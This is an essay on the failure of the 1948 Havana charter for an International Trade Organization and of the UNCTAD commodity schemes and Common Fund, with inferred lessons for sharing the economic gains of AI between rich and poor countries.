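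Article 15 let neighbouring countries give one another lower tariffs to build up an industry. The ITO had to allow this if the countries belonged to one economic region, the new industry needed the larger market, and the arrangement lasted no more than ten years before renewal. If no outside country was likely to suffer substantial injury, the arrangement would be approved if the ITO did not rule within two months. Latin American countries won this concession too, and the British were furious, since American officials had spent years attacking Britain's preferences within its empire. It is harder to say whom Article 15 alienated in the United States. The article weakened the rule of equal treatment, which free traders cared about, but business groups mostly complained about the exceptions as a whole.

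The American negotiators also wanted exceptions. Chase found from archives that they had secretly negotiated a trade treaty with Canada and pushed at Havana for a clause permitting free trade areas, so that the treaty would fit the rules. Neither country signed the treaty.

Foreign investment was in the charter partly because American companies had asked for protection for their property abroad. At Havana, the countries that received investment shifted the focus to their own rights. Article 12 recognised a government's right to decide whether and on what terms to admit foreign investment, to set ownership requirements, and to guard against investors interfering in its politics. It asked for "adequate security" in return, but American investors feared that its loose wording would leave them with less protection than they already had. In June 1949 the Committee for Economic Development, a research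 group run mostly by company executives, advised Congress to ratify the charter only without the investment provisions. Five of the thirty members dissented because they found the whole charter too vague to serve American interests.

Countries that exported raw materials won chapter VI, which permitted commodity agreements and set rules for them. American officials thought such agreements inconsistent with the rest of the charter, but they expected producing countries to make them anyway and wanted consuming countries to have an equal say in running them. According to Graz, they also overrode the objections of their own Department of Agriculture to keep out buffer stocks, which UNCTAD would later favour. Americans who opposed government management of markets saw the chapter as more evidence of a drift towards planning. In April 1948, a report to the board of the US Chamber of Commerce recommended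 that the government reject the charter and reopen the talks, citing the charter's concessions to a philosophy of state planning and control.

### One country, one vote

Under the charter, each member would have one vote in the ITO, whatever its size. Kaya (2015), in *Designing the Multilateral Trading System*, shows from State Department papers that the Americans had wanted this from the start, so the rule was hardly another victory for poorer countries. The ITO would mostly make recommendations, leaving governments to carry them out, so outvoting a government would achieve little. The Americans also expected the ITO's coalitions to shift from issue to issue, and worried that weighted votes would strengthen the Europeans on cartels. Unlike the IMF, the ITO would hold no capital. As Will Clayton, who later led the American delegation at Havana, told senators, "we have a weighted voting position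 because we put in capital there."

Britain proposed weighted voting in London, with votes depending on trade, national income and population. In the spring of 1947 the Americans proposed a more limited version. It would have used the IMF's voting weights to elect the ITO's executive board and to decide balance-of-payments disputes, which were over whether a country short of foreign currency could restrict its imports. Kaya interprets this proposal as insurance in case the negotiations went badly. The Americans dropped it in December, once they had secured a rule that the ITO had to accept the IMF's findings on such questions.

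Toye describes the Americans as forced to abandon weighted voting. The papers Kaya cites make that doubtful, since only Chile and Colombia were on record against it at Havana, and Brazil's delegates had asked the Americans to pursue it. So it is misleading to say that the poorer countries extracted equal voting as a concession.

Equal voting still did a good deal of harm in Washington. Senator Hawkes of New Jersey said that nobody would make a deal giving an equal vote to a partner with a thousandth of his wealth. The International Chamber of Commerce made a sharper objection, arguing that the text was so ambiguous that its meaning would depend on votes inside the ITO, where the United States would have one among many. The National Foreign Trade Council worried that two thirds of the members could release a country from its obligations. Equal voting therefore made the vague exceptions look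 more dangerous. Kaya thinks business might have been less suspicious of them under weighted voting, which is plausible but impossible to check.

### The opponents and the missing champions

William Diebold, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave the standard explanation in *The End of the ITO* (1952). In Toye's summary, an "unholy alliance" of protectionists and free-trade purists defeated the charter. Protectionists such as Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado did not want foreigners to have any say over American tariffs and feared a kind of superstate. The purists thought the charter gave governments too much freedom to interfere with trade. Philip Cortney, who ran the perfume company Coty, told Clayton that having no charter would be better than having this one, and he compared the charter to the Munich agreement in the title of a book. Both groups presented themselves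 as defenders of free enterprise.

Toye adds that purist groups like the National Association of Manufacturers wanted some kind of trade organisation but thought this one would do more harm than good. Part of organised labour also opposed it.

The two sides could stop the charter without agreeing on an alternative, and the administration could not easily win over either. Removing the exceptions would have pleased exporters but given protectionists more to fear. It would also have required renegotiating with the 52 other signatories, most of whom had signed because of those exceptions.

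Most of the State Department officials who had championed the charter, including Clayton, left the government after Havana. Dean Acheson, who became Secretary of State in 1949, was willing to support it but, in Toye's judgement, lacked Clayton's conviction. President Truman did not send it to Congress until 28 April 1949, more than a year after the signing, because the North Atlantic Treaty and military aid to Europe came first. The administration asked for a joint resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house, rather than a treaty, which needs two thirds of the Senate. In January 1950 the House Foreign Affairs Committee could not take up the resolution because too few Democrats came to its meetings to make a quorum. Hearings began that spring, and in August the committee's chairman told Truman that the resolution would go no further for the time being.

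Toye writes that the outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 "sealed the ITO's fate" by filling Congress's timetable. Minkova's documents suggest that the ITO's prospects were already very poor. On 27 May, White House and State Department officials agreed that there was no hope of getting the charter through the Senate that year. The war probably ended a campaign that its managers had nearly given up.

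### Opposite promises at home and abroad

The administration had a good argument for the charter but could not use it in public. In a private talk in May 1948, Wilcox told the advisers who had been at Havana that the charter was "very one-sided" in America's favour. It would stop other countries from doing many things that they were doing or wanted to do, Wilcox said. The same limits applied to the United States, but it had no intention of doing the things they ruled out. Wilcox added that this was "not for publication".

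A protectionist senator might have found that persuasive. But the delegates of Chile or India would have heard of it within days. They had signed believing that the charter gave them room to protect new industries, and their governments still had to ratify it. So the public case stayed general. The US State Department's *Text of Memorandum for the President from the Secretary of State* (1949), released as Truman sent the charter to Congress, calls it a "code of principles". An earlier State Department pamphlet assured Americans that the charter would not limit their sovereignty. Critics could point to Article 13 and ask what the United States had received for it, and the officials who knew the best answer could not give it publicly.

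Wilcox was selling the charter to a friendly audience and may have exaggerated. The two beliefs are also unlikely to have both been entirely right, because exemptions as generous as poorer countries thought would have left those countries less restrained than Wilcox claimed. Vague wording let both sides sign, but explaining the charter clearly to one side could lose the other's support.

### What the United States did accept

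Congress approved American membership of the IMF and the World Bank in 1945, so it was not against international economic institutions as such. GATT also went ahead, though Congress never voted on it.

| Institution | Subject | Voting | American consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF and World Bank | Exchange rates and lending | Weighted, mostly by capital paid in | Congress approved membership |
| GATT | Tariffs, with rules to protect the tariff cuts | Equal, but usually by consensus | The president used existing powers |
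| ITO | Tariffs, quotas, employment, investment, cartels and commodities | Equal | Congress never voted |

Cost does not explain why Congress approved the IMF and the World Bank but not the ITO. Kindleberger (1951), in *Bretton Woods Reappraised*, put the World Bank's resources at some $8 billion, whereas the ITO would make rules and needed no money to lend. Weighted voting probably helped the two lenders, although Kaya notes that some members of Congress thought the American share of votes too small even there, where the United States had a veto. Timing and subject may have mattered as much. Congress approved the lenders in the last year of the war, and exchange rates do not threaten a particular factory in a member's district as a tariff cut does.

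GATT shows that a trade agreement could survive with equal voting. Its 23 founders exchanged 45,000 tariff concessions on $10 billion of trade, about a fifth of the world's total (Manak 2025, *The Founding History of the WTO and Role of the United States*). They copied much of GATT's text word for word from the draft ITO charter and intended the ITO to absorb the agreement. Article 17 of the *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization* treats the Geneva tariff talks as if they had taken place under the charter.

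Truman could join GATT without a vote because Congress had, in a sense, already consented. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 let the president cut any tariff by up to half in exchange for cuts by other countries. Congress granted this power for three years and then renewed it for fixed terms. The Geneva negotiators knew these limits before the talks began, and the power's expiry in June 1948 gave them a reason to hurry. An order Truman signed in February 1947 also gave American industries a way out of tariff cuts.

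In November 1950 a State Department official, John O'Gara, advised Acheson to give up the charter and ask Congress only to renew the trade act and allow a small organisation for GATT. He argued that GATT already contained the same basic trade rules and that another fight over the ITO would probably end in defeat or long delay. On 6 December the department announced the decision in a press release about the GATT talks then under way in England. Britain also decided not to ratify the charter. The New Zealand newspaper The Press commented in *Trade Charter Discarded* (1951) that the charter could have no real meaning without the United States.

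### How well the explanation holds

Neither house of Congress voted on the charter, so nobody knows how close it came to approval. Accounts often say that Congress refused to ratify it, but the resolution stalled in a committee controlled by the Democrats, who had regained both houses in the 1948 elections. *The Short but Significant Life of the International Trade Organization* (Drache, 2000), a sympathetic account of the organization's aims on employment and development, nevertheless blames a "Republican-dominated Congress".

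American business was divided over the ITO. Manak goes too far in writing that the deal had no support in Congress or the business community. By September 1949 Clayton and William Batt, the president of a large maker of ball bearings, had recruited 138 members for a committee in favour of the ITO. Coca-Cola and General Foods were among the companies behind it, and only one member resigned in its early months. General Electric's chairman joined the committee, but its president refused to lead the campaign, saying he lacked the faith and devotion it needed. The campaign was small, though, and had raised $22,725 by mid-June 1949.

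Public opinion does not seem to have been the obstacle either. In polls from 1947 and 1948, 59 per cent of Americans thought it important to have an organisation to increase world trade, though only about a third had heard of GATT or the trade agreements programme. Minkova found roughly as many favourable as hostile articles in the leading newspapers. The charter had broad but weak support and strongly committed opponents.

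Concessions to poorer countries can explain why the charter lost its natural allies, the exporters, but not all of the opposition to it. Exporters probably turned against the charter because of what happened at Havana. In its report, the Chamber of Commerce called the Havana text worse than the earlier drafts, and the National Foreign Trade Council objected to the exceptions, not to freer trade. But protectionists would have opposed a strict charter too. In 1947, during the Geneva talks, Congress passed a bill against wool imports, and one economist thought that only Truman's veto had saved the talks from disaster. Wool growing accounted for less than a thousandth of national income, but it had supporters in Congress from 23 states.

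GATT also weakened the case for the charter. By 1950 it was already cutting tariffs, so the administration could drop the ITO and still keep much of what it had wanted. Minkova thinks Truman would have found the decision much harder without GATT.

No government ever applied the charter, so its failure is no evidence about whether the exemptions would have helped good new industries or sheltered bad ones.

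### Consent first, and a narrow text

None of these historians discusses AI, so what follows is inference. Most proposals for sharing AI's gains would need domestic consent in the few states with frontier AI, much as the ITO needed it in the United States. The ITO's history suggests that organisers should get that consent for a narrow text before inviting other countries to negotiate within its terms.

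In the United States, this might mean asking Congress for something like the 1934 act. Congress could authorise the government to offer poorer countries up to a fixed amount of compute, or subsidised access to AI systems, for three years, with a right to withdraw it in an emergency. Foreign governments would then know how much American negotiators could deliver. The text would leave out export controls, data ownership and the taxation of AI companies, because each has its own opponents, and those opponents could combine. If the United States supplied most of the money or chips, Congress would probably expect weighted voting, for the reason Clayton gave about capital.

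Supporters would also need a public argument they could make to every audience. An official who tells Congress that cheap AI access will tie other countries to American technology, and tells those countries that it will make them more independent, has Wilcox's problem. The contradiction would be harder to hide now than in 1948.

The rule applies less well to China, because it comes from a country whose legislature can defeat its own government's agreements. Narrow proposals can also fail when opponents associate them with broader ones. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration proposed the Organization for Trade Cooperation, a modest body to administer GATT. Time's *The Fight Over GATT* reported that the proposal had stalled in committees of both houses of Congress, in part because opponents wrongly likened it to the ITO.

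A narrow agreement also does less for the countries it is meant to help. In the 1950s GATT concentrated on industrial tariffs, which mattered little to countries with hardly any industry, and many of them saw no reason to join.

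## The view that the economics were unsound: the commodity schemes

Unlike the ITO, commodity agreements did operate, some for decades, so they offer evidence of what happens after governments consent. Critics of the Common Fund think it would have failed even if every legislature had approved it and every donor had paid. Some price falls are permanent, because a rival country learns to grow the crop more cheaply or factories switch to a substitute. An agency that keeps buying at the old price will then run out of money, while the high price encourages growers to produce more of a crop that buyers want less.

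Critics also argue that UNCTAD confused insurance with aid. A scheme that steadies a price is insurance and should roughly break even, but one that raises the price is aid and needs new money every year. UNCTAD's 1976 resolution sought prices "remunerative and just to producers and equitable to consumers". In a chapter of Prakash's *Safeguarding Food Security in Volatile Global Markets* (2011), the economist Christopher Gilbert writes that consumer governments widely took "remunerative and just" to mean above the market price, and that producers did care more about higher prices than steadier ones. If so, the schemes were funded only to steady prices when their main purpose was to raise them.

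### How a buffer stock runs out of money

In a normal year, growers of an imaginary crop harvest 1,000 tonnes and buyers pay $100 a tonne. Every extra 10 tonnes on the market lowers the price by $1. Governments agree to keep the price between $90 and $110 and give a manager $30,000 to do it.

| Period | What happens | Price without the manager | What the manager does | Price with the manager | Cash left |
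|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Temporary dip:** year 1 | Growers harvest 1,200 tonnes | $80 | Buys 100 tonnes at $90 | $90 | $21,000 |
| Year 2 | Normal harvest | $100 | Nothing | $100 | $21,000 |
| Year 3 | Growers harvest only 800 tonnes | $120 | Sells 100 tonnes at $110 | $110 | $32,000 |
| **Lasting fall:** year 1 | Buyers switch to a substitute | $70 | Buys 200 tonnes at $90 | $90 | $12,000 |
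| Year 2, first eight months | No recovery | $70 | Buys 133 tonnes at $90 | $90 | Nothing |
| After that | No recovery | $70 | Nothing | $70 | Nothing |

In the temporary dip, growers get a better price in the glut, buyers get a better one in the shortage, and the fund ends up $2,000 ahead, less storage and interest. In the lasting fall, the fund runs out of money after 20 months. It then owns 333 tonnes that cost $30,000 and would fetch about $23,000 at the new price. It could not get that much, because selling the whole stock within a year would push the price down to about $37 a tonne.

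In the first year the manager sees only a price falling below $90 and cannot tell whether the fall is temporary or permanent. If it is temporary, the manager should buy. If it is permanent, the governments should lower the band, and each year they wait to find out costs $18,000.

The lasting fall also turns the scheme from insurance into aid. For 20 months growers receive $20 a tonne more than the market would pay them. The fund covers about a fifth of this extra income through the loss on its stock, and buyers pay the rest. That may be a reasonable way to help poor growers, but the governments had provided money only for insurance.

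Real markets are harder to manage than this one. Gilbert points out that commodity prices tend to stay low for long stretches and then jump briefly, so a manager may hold stocks for years before getting a chance to sell. Once an agency limits price swings, merchants expect less profit from buying cheap supplies and storing them, and the agency ends up storing what they used to store. When the price reaches the ceiling, the manager can sell only what the fund has already bought. If speculators think the stock is running low, they buy all of it at the ceiling price and wait for the price to rise further.

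Gilbert also cites Townsend's 1977 theoretical result that a scheme to fix a price will eventually exhaust any fund, even if it has chosen the right long-run price, because a long enough run of good harvests will eventually come. But that may take a long time, and Gilbert counts the tin agreement as effective for its first 25 years.

### The plan adopted at Nairobi

Before 1976 governments negotiated on one commodity at a time and mostly failed. UNCTAD's committee on commodities scheduled talks on 15 commodities in 1973 and 1974, but these produced little beyond general recommendations, according to the Commonwealth Secretariat's *The Evolution of Proposals on the Constituent Elements of the Common Fund* (1977). At Nairobi in 1976, UNCTAD adopted the Integrated Programme for Commodities, which put 18 commodities into one package. *Whither the Common Fund?* (1978), a briefing by Britain's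 Overseas Development Institute, lists ten core commodities: cocoa, coffee, copper, cotton, hard fibres such as sisal, jute, rubber, sugar, tea and tin. The other eight were bananas, bauxite, iron ore, manganese, meat, phosphates, timber, and vegetable oils and oilseeds.

Consuming countries would also have to help pay for the stocks. The Sri Lankan economist Kelegama, in *Gamani Corea and Commodity Price Stabilization*, an account of the programme and its chief advocate, calls this the programme's new principle. Under the existing tin agreement, consuming countries contributed only if they wanted to.

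The Common Fund was supposed to make all this cheaper. Suppose a coffee agreement needs $1 billion to buy stocks in one year, and a copper agreement needs $1 billion three years later, after the coffee agreement has sold its stocks. Separate funds would need $2 billion in total, but a common fund would need only $1 billion. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *The Common Fund* (1977) made this argument because different commodities' price cycles tend not to coincide. It also predicted that one large fund would borrow on better terms than many small ones, and that governments would reach agreements more easily if they knew the money was there.

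The saving from pooling disappears if coffee and copper slump in the same year, because the common fund then needs the full $2 billion. The Overseas Development Institute reported that some studies had found that commodity prices tend to rise and fall together. One would expect them to fall together in a recession, which cuts demand for almost everything. Later events mostly favoured the sceptics. By 1981 commodity prices had reached their lowest level for 30 years, as Fortin (1984) notes in *UNCTAD and Commodities*. A pooled fund would have had many members asking for money at once and few paying any back.

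UNCTAD also proposed a second account, called the second window, to fund projects for commodities that buffer stocks could not help. Jute was the clearest case, because demand for it was in long-term decline and supporting its price would have required an ever-growing stock or ever-smaller export quotas. Growers stood to gain more from research, better quality and sales promotion. Western governments replied that the World Bank and the regional development banks already paid for such projects. African countries disagreed, and their support for the Fund came to depend on its doing more than storing commodities.

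Corea himself had reservations about the second account. Kelegama reports that he feared aid activities would destroy the main argument for the Fund, that it would serve both producers and consumers and run on strict financial principles. UNCTAD's critics drew the same distinction between insurance and aid. Corea wanted to keep the Fund as insurance, but many of its intended beneficiaries wanted aid.

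### What happened to the $6 billion

| When | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | $10.7 billion | UNCTAD's early estimate for stocks of 18 commodities, including grains |
| Mid-1970s | $11–13 billion | The World Bank's estimate, about half of it for grains |
| 1976 | $6 billion | The proposed Common Fund: $2 billion from governments and $4 billion in loans |
| 1978 | $500 million | Corea's compromise figure for governments' direct contributions |
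| 1980 | $400 million | The first account, for buffer stocks, in the agreed treaty |
| 1980 | $70 million | Guaranteed minimum for the second account |
| 1980 | $280 million | Target for voluntary gifts to the second account |

Nobody was sure how much the stocks would cost. UNCTAD allowed about $1.1 billion each for coffee and copper, $1.2 billion for sugar and only $90 million for tea. The American government thought copper alone would need about $5 billion, which would have taken five sixths of the Fund. The Commonwealth Secretariat warned that a fund with too little money could make price swings worse by encouraging speculators to bet against it.

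The two sides also disagreed about who should provide the cash. Western governments wanted each commodity organisation to collect 75 per cent of its greatest possible need from its own members and deposit it with the Fund, which would borrow the other 25 per cent. UNCTAD proposed the reverse. For a coffee stock costing $1.1 billion, members would have had to deposit $825 million under the Western plan and $275 million under UNCTAD's. Talks in November 1977 broke up after four weeks. The $400 million in the ministers' eventual compromise would have paid for little more than a third of the coffee stock and nothing else.

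The treaty had the 90 ratifications it needed by January 1986, but the countries that had ratified did not yet account for enough of the Fund's capital. The United States, which would have been the largest contributor, never ratified, and the Fund came into being in 1989 without it. Voluntary contributions were disappointing too. The Philippines, which pledged $50 million when it hosted UNCTAD's 1979 conference, had backed away from that figure by 1988.

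### Who would have gained

In 1978, the Overseas Development Institute published estimates of how much each group of countries traded in the 18 commodities and what each group would pay towards $500 million under two formulas.

| Group | Share of world trade in the 18 commodities | Payment on the UN's scale, which reflects ability to pay | Payment by trade share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western developed countries | 58.5% | $344 million | $293 million |
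| Centrally planned economies | 10.7% | $116 million | $53 million |
| Oil exporters in OPEC | 3.2% | $11 million | $16 million |
| Other developing countries | 27.6% | $29 million | $138 million |

The briefing states that developed countries accounted for more than two thirds of this trade and would therefore receive most of the benefit from stable prices. Its own table puts their share at 58.5 per cent. The share exceeds two thirds only if the Soviet bloc and other centrally planned economies are included, which raises it to 69.2 per cent. The lower figure is probably right for Western countries, since $293 million is also 58.6 per cent of $500 million. On either figure, the richer countries did most of the trading.

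But a country's share of trade is a poor measure of what it would gain. The 18 commodities made up 28.6 per cent of Japan's imports and 0.3 per cent of its exports. Steadier prices would have helped Japan to plan, but higher prices would have cost it money. The same commodities made up about 56 per cent of the least developed countries' exports. So rich countries would gain most, as claimed, only if the Fund stuck to insurance. If it drifted into raising prices, they would pay most of the cost. Corea replied that UNCTAD had already left out grain and many minerals, which rich countries exported.

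### Producers against producers

The programme was meant to produce about 16 commodity agreements. It produced only one new agreement with powers to steady prices, for natural rubber in 1979. Agreements on jute and tropical timber covered research, information and promotion.

Producers could block a scheme without any help from rich countries, as happened with tea. India and Sri Lanka, the established exporters, were willing to support the price through export quotas. Kenya, which had invested heavily in new tea plantations, refused because the agreement would have raised the price for India at Kenya's expense. Suppose that each exporter must cut sales to 90 per cent of their past level, and that this raises the price by 20 per cent. A country that expects to go on selling 100 tonnes now sells 90 and earns 8 per cent more. A country that sold 100 tonnes but has planted enough to sell 200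 must also stop at 90, and it loses nearly half of what it would have earned.

Other large producers made similar calculations. Chile, the developing world's biggest copper producer, had low costs and preferred to take customers from its rivals, according to Fortin. Ivory Coast, the largest cocoa producer, stayed out of the 1980 cocoa agreement. Even countries that join an agreement have a reason to cheat, because each does best when the others restrict their exports and it does not.

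Rubber producers succeeded because they were few and united. They controlled over 90 per cent of world exports, most belonged to the same regional association, and they already had an agreement among themselves to fall back on if the talks with consumers failed. They succeeded without the Common Fund, which would not open for another ten years.

### Tin in 1985 and coffee in 1989

The tin agreement was a large and lasting failure. The International Tin Council, which ran it, tried to hold a floor price too high for the market of the 1980s and had no procedure for revising its price range. Brazil, which had not joined, expanded its output to take advantage of the price members were supporting. The United States, the largest consumer, and Bolivia, a major exporter, stayed out of the last agreement.

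The manager of the buffer stock bought tin for future delivery as well as for cash, and the Council's commitments grew far beyond its funds. A speaker told the House of Lords that the manager had repeatedly warned members that the money was running out (Hansard, 1985). Producing countries agreed in principle to provide another £60 million, which the speaker called "a drop in the ocean". It was about a fifteenth of what the Council turned out to owe.

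On 24 October 1985 the Council stopped trading and defaulted on almost £900 million owed to banks and metal brokers, according to *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986). The price of tin had fallen from over £10,000 a tonne in January to £8,140 by then, an MP for Cornwall, a tin-mining county, told the Commons (Hansard, 1985). Talks with the creditors broke down the following March. The default also made banks less willing to lend to any buffer stock, which hurt the Common Fund before it had opened.

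The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 instead gave each exporting country a quota, and importing members admitted only coffee with a certificate from the organisation that ran the scheme. Governments could therefore raise the price without a central stock, but exporters had to store or destroy whatever they could not sell. The United States agreed to pay more for coffee partly to support Latin American governments after the Cuban revolution.

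By the 1980s drinkers wanted more mild arabica coffee, but the quotas were based on past sales and could not adjust. Producers sold their surplus at large discounts to countries outside the agreement, and member countries resented paying more than non-members for the same beans. In Brazil, many people thought the main beneficiary was the government's coffee institute. The United States lost its political reason to pay as the Cold War ended, and members suspended the quotas on 4 July 1989.

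The World Bank's *From cartels to cooperation in agriculture and metals markets*, a recent summary of a century of such agreements, blames the collapse on Viet Nam's emergence as a major exporter. Gilbert dates Viet Nam's emergence to the early 1990s, after the quotas had ended. That order fits the 1989 disputes better, though exporters may have seen the competition coming, and frozen quotas would probably not have survived it.

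The rubber agreement avoided tin's mistake by revising its price band with a formula based on past prices, so the floor fell when the market weakened. This protected the fund, but producers saw little point in a floor that followed the market, and disputes over each downward revision persisted. During the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the agreement's pricing rules caused it to sell stock into a weak market. Malaysia gave notice of withdrawal in 1999, followed by Sri Lanka and Thailand.

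The tin and rubber agreements illustrate the critics' case well. An agreement that defended its price floor could go bankrupt, and one that let the floor fall lost the producers, who had wanted higher prices.

### Steady prices and unsteady incomes

Even if a fund had unlimited money and kept the price steady, it might not help growers. Without the fund, a bad harvest would raise the price, and the higher price would make up for some of what they lost.

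Suppose growers harvest 800 tonnes one year and 1,200 the next, and buyers always spend $100,000 in total. The price is $125 a tonne in the bad year and about $83 in the good one, so growers earn $100,000 in both. If a buffer stock keeps the price at $100, growers earn $80,000 in the bad year and $120,000 in the good one, so steadying the price makes their income less steady.

Growers who dislike risk might then plant less of the crop, raising the price for buyers. In *Risk Aversion, Supply Response, and the Optimality of Random Prices*, Stiglitz and Newbery worked out when price stabilisation leaves both producers and consumers worse off and when both gain. They also found that the effects could differ in kind once producers had adjusted.

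How much this matters depends on why the price moves. The result is most worrying for crops, because the harvest often drives their price. Industrial demand drives most metal prices, so a mine's output need not fall when the price rises, and a steadier price does give the mine a steadier income. But much of the instability in many developing countries' earnings came from changes in the amount they managed to export, as Fortin observes, and no buffer stock could have prevented those changes.

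### Corea's reply

Corea replied that the critics had the cause backwards, and that a lack of money had kept governments from setting up buffer stocks. He argued that storage was possible because rich countries already kept strategic stocks of all kinds of goods. He also rejected the claim that the plan was an affront to free markets, since developed countries were spending between $125 billion and $150 billion a year on subsidies to their own farmers. Corea thought that the Fund would have led to more agreements, and that without it the individual negotiations stalled, partly because the argument about the Fund took up everyone's energy.

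Koning, Calo and Jongeneel (2004), in *Fair trade in tropical crops is possible*, make the best case for Corea's side. They argue that agreements failed for political reasons, including rich countries' refusal to pay, and that the coffee quotas did moderate the fall in prices until 1989. They think governments could have dealt with free riders, for example by negotiating on several commodities at once so that a country that lost on one gained on another. They do not deny that there were quarrels over quotas or that officials pocketed the proceeds, but they attribute these problems to faulty design.

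Prices after the agreements ended give this view some support. Gilbert compared each commodity's price with the general level of non-fuel commodity prices, setting the last year of control at 100.

| Commodity | First year after control (year 0) | Year 2 | Average of years 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocoa | 66 | 62 | 67 |
| Coffee | 64 | 62 | 115 |
| Natural rubber | 103 | 111 | 190 |
| Sugar | 59 | 81 | 123 |
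| Tin | 56 | 45 | 41 |
| Average | 69 | 72 | 107 |

Prices fell by about 30 per cent on average in the first year after controls ended, which suggests that the agreements had been holding them up. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because stocks flooded the market when controls ended, and some agreements may have ended because new supplies were on the way. Still, demand for coffee barely responds to its price in the short run, so exporters as a group very likely earned more with quotas than without.

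Farmers did not necessarily receive the extra money. In Indonesia, much of the benefit from coffee quotas seems to have gone to people with the influence to obtain export rights. Koning and colleagues point out that most coffee drinkers are richer than coffee growers, so the transfer may be worth having even if some of it doesn't reach farmers. The evidence that the schemes steadied prices is weaker. The World Bank finds that volatility fell for tin and wheat, rose for sugar and was similar for the rest.

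Corea was partly right that the schemes needed more money. Cocoa's buffer stock never had enough, in part because the United States and Ivory Coast stayed out, and the tin agreement would have lasted longer with a larger stock of funds. But more money would not have persuaded Kenya to accept a tea quota or Chile to stop competing in copper, and tin would still have needed a lower floor price. The IMF had set up a facility to lend to countries for buffer stocks, and they hardly used it in its first five years. UNCTAD blamed this on consuming countries' reluctance to join in. That may be true, but it means the schemes lacked more than finance.

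### The Common Fund today

By the time it opened, the Fund was like a banker with "a severely limited clientele", as Corea put it. Only the rubber and cocoa agreements still had price clauses. The first account never operated, and the Fund has spent its money on the development projects that Corea had not wanted at its centre.

The Common Fund for Commodities reports that it supported 367 projects worth about $246 million between 1991 and 2025, or about $7 million a year. At first it gave almost entirely grants, but since reforms in 2014 it has mostly invested in businesses that might pay the money back, such as companies that buy from small farmers. In September 2025 it launched a separate fund of more than $100 million for such investments.

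In 2022 and 2023 the Common Fund for Commodities received 746 proposals asking for $665 million and approved 33 of them for about $30 million, according to its *Annual Report 2023*. The Fund's managers are still asking governments to resume voluntary contributions.

### Insurance and aid for the age of AI

None of these economists applies the lessons of tin to AI, so that step is an inference. The commodity schemes suggest that a plan to share AI's gains should keep insurance and aid in separate accounts, avoid fixing prices or quantities, and collect its money in cash.

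Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year from call centres and other office work for foreign companies. It needs insurance if a recession abroad cuts this to $6 billion for a year or two, but aid if AI takes over the work for good. At first nobody will know which has happened, so the insurance should end on its own. It could pay half of the gap between each year's earnings and the average of the previous five years. After a permanent fall to $6 billion, the country would get $2 billion in the first year, $1.6 billion in the second, and less each year until the payments stopped after the fifth. The insurer would know in advance that the total would be $6 billion, whereas defending a price can cost any amount.

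The IMF once ran a scheme that compensated countries for shortfalls in their export earnings. Koning and colleagues object that it helped governments more than farmers, and that from 1983 only countries ready to negotiate their policies with the IMF could draw on it. An AI version would need rules from the start for how the money reaches workers.

When the insurance ran out, a separate account with its own donors would openly pay aid. The coffee agreement is the best argument against separating the two. For years it moved money to poorer countries through the price of coffee, and Congress might never have approved the same sum as foreign aid. But American support ended when the political reason for it did, and the poorer countries had no promise of aid to fall back on.

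Fixing the price of AI access would cause the same problem as fixing the price of rubber. AI access was getting cheaper fast in early 2025, so negotiators would have to revise the fixed price constantly or leave poorer countries paying too much. Fixing quantities would bring back the tea dispute. If each country's share of a common pool of compute depended on its current use, a country that had just trained its first few thousand engineers would be in Kenya's position. IAASTD's *Agriculture at a Crossroads* (2009), an international assessment of farming, concluded for similar reasons that a buffer stock should never allocate quotas. Compute may differ from commodities in other ways, but fast-growing countries will always object to shares based on past use.

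Money that governments have already paid in is worth more than pledges, as the Common Fund's voluntary target showed. It is also worth more than a stock of the commodity a scheme is trying to support. The Tin Council's main asset was tin, which lost value just when the Council needed to borrow against it. A fund that held shares in AI companies might do better, because those shares would probably be valuable if AI were replacing call-centre workers. But the shares could also crash while the workers were still unemployed, so the fund would need enough cash to cover several years of payments.

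## The view that powerful states blocked them: the New International Economic Order

Governments ran price agreements for tin and coffee for decades before the agreements collapsed, but they never tried most of what developing countries asked for in 1974. Defenders of the New International Economic Order stress this difference and argue that the programme was defeated without being shown to be wrong. The countries that gained from the existing rules could keep them by refusing any change, and they did so.

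*Legal Aspects of the New International Economic Order* opens with a passage from 1974 in which Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's president, stated the grievance. He explained that poor nations were complaining not only because they were poor but because they believed that "within the existing structures of economic interaction we must remain poor". If that was right, sensible domestic policy could never be enough to end their poverty, and only the governments that benefited from those structures could change them.

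Anis Chowdhury, an economist and former senior UN official, puts this view most plainly, concluding in *A Bleak Future 50 Years after the New International Economic ‘Non-order’?* (2024) that the developed world "ensured NIEO's failure". Jomo Kwame Sundaram, a Malaysian economist who often writes with Chowdhury, takes the same view. In 2015 the historian Nils Gilman also blamed a "deliberate and concerted strategy" by Northern leaders, but he thought the South's own choices had made the failure worse (quoted in Svetličič, 2022). More recently, in *The NIEO as Usable Past*, Gilman has called the failure "broadly overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one might not have saved the programme.

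### The demands of 1974

On 1 May 1974 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration, which set out principles, and the Programme of Action, which turned them into measures. Six groups of demands mattered most.

| Demand | Whose agreement it needed | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Control of natural resources, including the right to nationalise | Mostly the host state's own | Kuwait, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia took over their oil industries between 1975 and 1980 |
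| A code of conduct for multinational companies | The companies' home governments | A UN commission never settled the text and was replaced in 1994 |
| Technology on better terms, under another code | Governments whose firms owned the technology | UNCTAD talks from 1978 to 1985 produced no code |
| Export prices linked to import prices | Consuming countries | No link, and a much reduced Common Fund |
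| Debt renegotiation, case by case | Creditor governments and banks | No general scheme for the poorest debtors until 1996 |
| More votes at the World Bank and a larger part in IMF decisions | Existing members, voting by weight | Small changes between 2005 and 2015 |

The demand that came closest to success was control over natural resources, which states could mostly achieve by themselves. A government can take over an oilfield on its territory, even if the foreign owner's government protests, sues or threatens. But no African finance minister could raise their country's vote at the World Bank, where votes depend on each member's share of the capital.

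Some measures went further than the headings suggest. Governments asked for limits on the profits foreign companies could take home, and asked rich countries not to build new factories for synthetic materials where natural ones could meet the need, which would have protected rubber and cotton growers from competition with plastics and nylon. They also wanted rich countries to consider handing back the customs duties they collected on poor countries' goods. If a European country charged a 10 per cent duty on $500 million of such imports, the $50 million it raised would go to the exporting countries or to their development.

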